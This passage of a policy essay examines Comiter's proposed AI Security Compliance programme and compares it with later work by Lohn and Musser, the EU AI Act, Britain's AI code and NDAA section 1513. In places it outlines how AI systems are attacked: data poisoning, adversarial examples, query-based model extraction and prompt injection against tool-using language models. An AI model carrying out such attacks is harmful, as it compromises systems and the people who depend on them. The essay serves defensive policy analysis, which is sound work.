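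The possible harm also differs. In Comiter's examples, a model mostly gives a wrong answer, and the damage depends on what a car or a filter does with it. Vassilev and colleagues describe language models that can search company files, browse the web and run commands on a computer, and they list the compromise of connected resources among the attacks on such systems. Comiter could hardly have foreseen all this in August 2019, when few people used language models as assistants. His broader point about patches has held up better, because the warning by Vassilev and colleagues that defences are "empirical and limited in nature" applies to prompt injection too.

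## The proposed AI Security Compliance programme

Since engineers can't reliably patch these weaknesses, Comiter wants rules that make attacks harder to carry out and limit the damage when they succeed. His AI Security Compliance programme covers deciding whether to use AI, building and running the system, and responding to an attack. Regulators would adapt a general version to their own industries.

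Comiter names PCI compliance, the payment-card industry's security standard, as the model for the programme. The major card companies created it in the 2000s for businesses that store, process or transmit card details. It requires them, among other things, to protect stored card numbers, restrict who can see them, keep logs and test their defences. Large merchants generally need an outside assessor, while small ones can usually assess themselves with a questionnaire. Card companies and banks enforce the standard through contracts, and a business that ignores it risks fines or losing the ability to take cards.

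Comiter doesn't say which of these features he wants to copy. The general approach suits AI because it requires sensible precautions without guaranteeing that they will always work. But a shop knows exactly what it has to protect, and it is simpler for an assessor to check whether the shop has encrypted its card numbers than to confirm that a model will withstand attack.

### Deciding whether to use AI

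Before building a system, its owner would carry out an "AI suitability test" with five questions:

- What value does the system add?
- How easily could an adversary attack it?
- How much damage would an attack do?
- What would it cost to go without the system?
- Are there alternatives that don't use AI?

The question of the system's value overlaps heavily with the question of going without it. The result is a level of AI use, ranging from full autonomy through degrees of human oversight to no AI. Comiter cites an American nuclear command system as a precedent for holding back. It still ran on 1970s technology because newer computers would have brought new vulnerabilities.

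One of Comiter's two main cases is a military system that identifies an enemy's aircraft by their radar signatures. Even if the system's owner keeps the training data perfectly secret, the enemy can record the same signatures from its own aircraft, train a similar model and use that to design an attack. Comiter concludes that AI may be a poor choice here. He doesn't work through the other questions for this case, but the potential damage also counts against using AI, since an enemy bomber mistaken for a friendly plane could kill many people. The decision would still depend on how well human operators or other methods could do the job.

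The other case is a social network's filter for extremist content, which is also easy to attack, but Comiter would still use AI for it. He argues that an attack would, at worst, leave the network as if it had no filter, and that perhaps nothing else can check so much material. People would audit samples of the content and review more of it by hand if the filter seemed compromised. Since both systems are vulnerable, the decision to use AI depends on how much harm an attack would do and whether anything else could do the job.

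Comiter underestimates the harm in the second case. A network that relies on a filter may employ fewer moderators than one without a filter, so a sudden failure could leave more extremist material online. An attacker might also trick the filter into removing legitimate posts. Comiter later lists content filters among the high-risk private uses that should face mandatory rules, which is hard to reconcile with his description of "low collateral damage" here.

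The test has no formula for combining the answers. Comiter suggests looking at how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, analyses costs. Regulators would write specific tests for sensitive fields and general guidelines for others. Owners would also test systems already in use and, in some cases, take vulnerable ones offline until they had updated them. A company that had made a good-faith effort to carry out the test might face milder consequences if an attack later occurred. That gives companies a reason to do the test, but they would be judging their own projects, and a company that wants to launch a product can usually find a favourable answer. As a safeguard, Comiter says companies should be able to justify their claims about value to an outside reviewer.

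### Checking and restricting data

Owners would also examine how they collected their training data. They would ask whether an adversary knew about the collection or could have influenced the data, how staff had prepared it, and what was inaccurate or missing. Depending on the answers, they might remove suspect records, prepare the data again or collect more. Much of this would be worthwhile even if nobody attacked, because faulty sensors and gaps in the data also cause models to fail. This review would be much harder for a language model trained on text from across the internet, given how few poisoned documents Souly and colleagues needed.

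Comiter wants training data for critical systems kept private by default, with written policies and well-reasoned exceptions. He also wants to make data more "sticky", meaning harder to copy and easier to trace if it leaks, for instance by encrypting it separately for each user and application. Federal policy at the time instead encouraged agencies to share data. The Pentagon had a practical reason to share, since military datasets are expensive to collect and prepare. Secrecy also wouldn't help in the aircraft case.

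### Protecting systems and responding to attacks

Comiter calls datasets, models and design details "soft" assets because organisations often protect them less carefully than passwords. Under his programme, operators of critical systems would encrypt these assets, control the decryption keys and keep design details secret.

Edge devices are harder to protect. Anyone can buy a self-driving car and try to study the model on its computer. Comiter expects encryption to be important in preventing this, but the car has to decrypt the model to run it. Encryption therefore helps only if something, such as the protected hardware that ShadowNet uses, keeps the decrypted version out of the owner's reach.

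Operators would also watch for intruders and for people probing a model through its normal public interface. Probing is hard to recognise. In Comiter's example, someone who sends a content filter the same image a hundred times may be an attacker trying out different alterations or a developer testing new software. He asks operators to invest in telling the two apart but doesn't say how.

When prevention fails, operators would follow a response plan prepared in advance. A social network might bring in human reviewers, while the military would replace or retrain the compromised model. Comiter's example is the video of the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. Facebook's systems automatically removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads, but the company needed other techniques for the rest. He also wants police to treat suspicious graffiti on road signs as a possible attack and send officers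 at once.

Each organisation would also keep a map of the datasets, models and tools that its AI systems share. If someone poisoned a dataset, administrators could immediately see which other systems were trained on it. This is among the most useful parts of the programme, and it requires no advance in AI research. But a company's map of its own systems wouldn't show which other companies bought the same model from the same supplier, and Comiter had warned about weaknesses shared in this way. Suppliers or regulators would need to keep a wider map to track them.

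### Who would have to comply

Compliance would be mandatory for government uses of AI and for companies selling AI systems to the government. An agency could apply for a waiver if a successful attack would have no effect. Private users would have to comply if an attack could seriously harm society or public safety, and could otherwise choose. Comiter divides enforcement by field:

| Use of AI | Proposed enforcer |
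|---|---|
| Military | The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's AI office |
| Police | The Justice Department, which could make compliance a condition of grants |
| Social networks | Whoever enforces any new regulation of the industry, which Congress could require to include compliance |
| Self-driving cars | The Transportation Department or one of its agencies, such as NHTSA |
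| Other consumer products | Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

Comiter chose the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to administer the programme because it was supposed to oversee all significant military AI projects. The Pentagon merged the center into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, so his plan would now need a different administrator.

Comiter doesn't propose specific penalties. Regulators would decide how to hold organisations responsible and would explain the consequences in advance. The legal standard would be reasonable effort, since no company can prevent every attack. This is fair to companies that take precautions, but it doesn't settle how much effort is enough, which would be the most important question in a dispute.

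### Secrecy, fairness and other costs

Comiter's most serious concern about secrecy is that it makes it harder to check whether an AI system is fair. Researchers often do this by examining published data and models or querying the system through a public interface, practices that he acknowledges "double as a list of worst practices" for security. His example is software that helps courts decide on bail. Defendants have a strong interest in letting outsiders test it for bias, but the same openness could help someone manipulate it.

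Comiter suggests limiting audits to a trusted third party, much as he proposed independent auditors for health data in 2018. This could work for a planned inspection, but it wouldn't replace open research, because publication also lets other people find faults the auditor wasn't asked to look for. Comiter doesn't say who would choose or pay the auditor, or what it could publish, and those details would largely determine whether defendants had reason to trust the auditor.

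He also concedes that the same rules would have to work for tiny startups and the largest corporations, in a field that changes quickly, and that companies would complain about the burden or deny that their products were high-risk. To address these problems, he proposes tailoring the rules to each industry and concentrating on the most dangerous uses.

### Lohn's system-level defences

In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2020) agreed that patching often can't fix these flaws. To show how easy an attack can be, he altered a photograph of a Georgetown building so that an image classifier classified it as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Each version he tried took 20 lines of code or fewer. Lohn wanted policymakers to weigh the risks and benefits of each use, as in Comiter's suitability test, but he didn't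 propose a compliance programme. He also wanted them to put more effort into designing systems that can survive a mistake by one model.

A car that misreads a stop sign might still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic, or because its software takes into account that intersections usually have stop signs. Comiter's programme includes human oversight but doesn't require this kind of backup. That is a serious omission, because an input attack may succeed without anyone breaking into the system or stealing its data. Unlike better encryption, backup sensors would help in that situation.

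Lohn also describes a commercial obstacle to protecting models. An attacker may need only a few hundred or a few thousand queries to learn how a model works, so its owner could limit how many each customer can make, but this reduces income if the owner charges per query. Lohn is more cautious than Comiter about using such attacks as weapons. He sees military benefits but suggests that restraint may be wise for the United States, which has the most to lose if AI is insecure.

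### The case for using existing security practice

In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), Musser, Lohn and colleagues argued against handling AI flaws separately from other software flaws. Their report came out of a July 2022 workshop of specialists from industry, universities and government. Security teams already have a public catalogue of known software flaws, a scoring system for their severity, and a procedure for researchers to warn vendors privately before publishing. The participants thought these were "likely broad enough" for many AI flaws, provided security staff got help from people who understood machine learning.

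Musser and colleagues acknowledge that AI flaws differ from other software flaws. Fixing one may mean retraining the model at great expense, and the new version may perform worse on ordinary inputs. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack, since someone wearing sunglasses near a face-recognition camera may be trying to evade it or may only be shielding their eyes from the sun. The participants didn't think these differences justified a separate set of processes, and the report recommends extending cybersecurity law instead of regulating AI security separately.

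The existing procedures work least well for flaws that nobody can patch. A researcher who finds an ordinary flaw normally keeps it quiet until the vendor has a fix. At the workshop, one participant argued for more secrecy about flaws without a fix, because publishing them would help attackers. Another wanted to tell users so that they could protect themselves. The group reached no consensus.

Even so, the report and Comiter's proposal are closer than they first appear. He too would rely on existing regulators, and much of his programme is ordinary security work, such as encryption and intrusion detection, so little of it needs its own bureaucracy. The catalogue and scoring system deal with known flaws, while his suitability test comes earlier, when an organisation is deciding whether to use AI. But Musser and colleagues also recommend managing risk throughout a system's life, including asking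 where it is safe to use a model.

The bigger disagreement is over whether compliance should be compulsory. The participants wanted agencies to set concrete minimum standards, but they thought it was too early for comprehensive legislation on liability for AI flaws. There was little evidence of real attacks. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, had compiled a list of cases. As of September 2022, the only attack on the list that happened outside research and matched a standard type was the poisoning of the chatbot Tay.

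The low count isn't very reassuring, though, because attacks could go unreported. Musser and colleagues explain that many security teams couldn't recognise one, and that companies had reasons not to disclose those they found. Companies also had little incentive to prevent attacks. As one participant put it, adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while "adding defenses can take hundreds". And the United States had no general cybersecurity law that placed clear duties on most companies, so extending existing law to AI would still leave most with few. The workshop's case for using existing processes is good, but Comiter is more convincing on mandates, at least where an attack would hurt people who had no say in the decision to use AI.

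### Comparison with present rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned part of Comiter's idea into law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. The 2021 draft, which Musser and colleagues quote, named data poisoning and adversarial examples, and the final version also covers attacks that extract confidential information. The article leaves the methods of protection largely open, whereas Comiter lists particular steps.

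The Act also differs from Comiter's proposal in what it covers. It exempts military systems, and Article 15 doesn't directly apply to self-driving cars, which come under EU vehicle law, or to ordinary content filters on social networks. These are among the uses that worried Comiter most. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027, so companies may not have to meet Article 15 yet.

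Britain's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, is closer to Comiter's programme in its details. Organisations that follow it track and protect their data and models, secure their supply chains, test systems before release and monitor them afterwards. The code is voluntary, as Comiter proposed for low-risk private uses, but he wanted mandatory rules for other uses.

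The nearest American equivalent is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorization act. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. It applies to training data and model weights as well as code, so it includes most of what Comiter called soft assets. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems. Like Comiter, Congress wanted to avoid holding back innovation, so it told the department to weigh security against the harm of slowing AI development.

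The main element missing from section 1513 is the suitability test, as the section covers how to secure AI but not whether a particular job should use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) identifies other parts of the act that are relevant to that decision. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the department's AI, and section 1533 creates a team to develop ways of assessing models, including their performance and security.

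Section 1513 doesn't mention Comiter, and no official document found so far cites his report as a source for any of these rules. The similarities aren't evidence that he influenced them, since anyone who set out to secure AI systems would probably arrive at many of the same measures.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the framework. Congress set no deadline for it but required a progress update within 180 days, by June 2026. It also told the department to build, as far as feasible, on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its existing scheme for checking contractors' security. The law firm Crowell & Moring reflected this link in the title of its note to clients, *CMMC for AI?* (2026). In July 2026, however, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to start in November. It kept self-assessments but dropped the planned requirement for third-party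 certification, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*.

Comiter had predicted complaints about the burden of compliance, and the suspension shows how much such complaints can matter. The Pentagon blamed prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors for driving small contractors away, according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the department received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that more than half supported the pause. By late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the scheme, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026).

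The Pentagon has suspended outside certification of its contractors, but it still requires them to meet its security standards and can evaluate them itself. This suggests that independent checks may be harder to provide than rules. Comiter's plan for trusted auditors has the same problem, because they would need to understand machine learning as well as ordinary security.

Congress may also create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which is proposed in a subcommittee text for the next defence act, published by the House Armed Services Committee. Comiter's programme would make operators prepare for attacks and respond to them, but it includes no general duty to report them, so other organisations might not learn of an attack until they suffered the same one.
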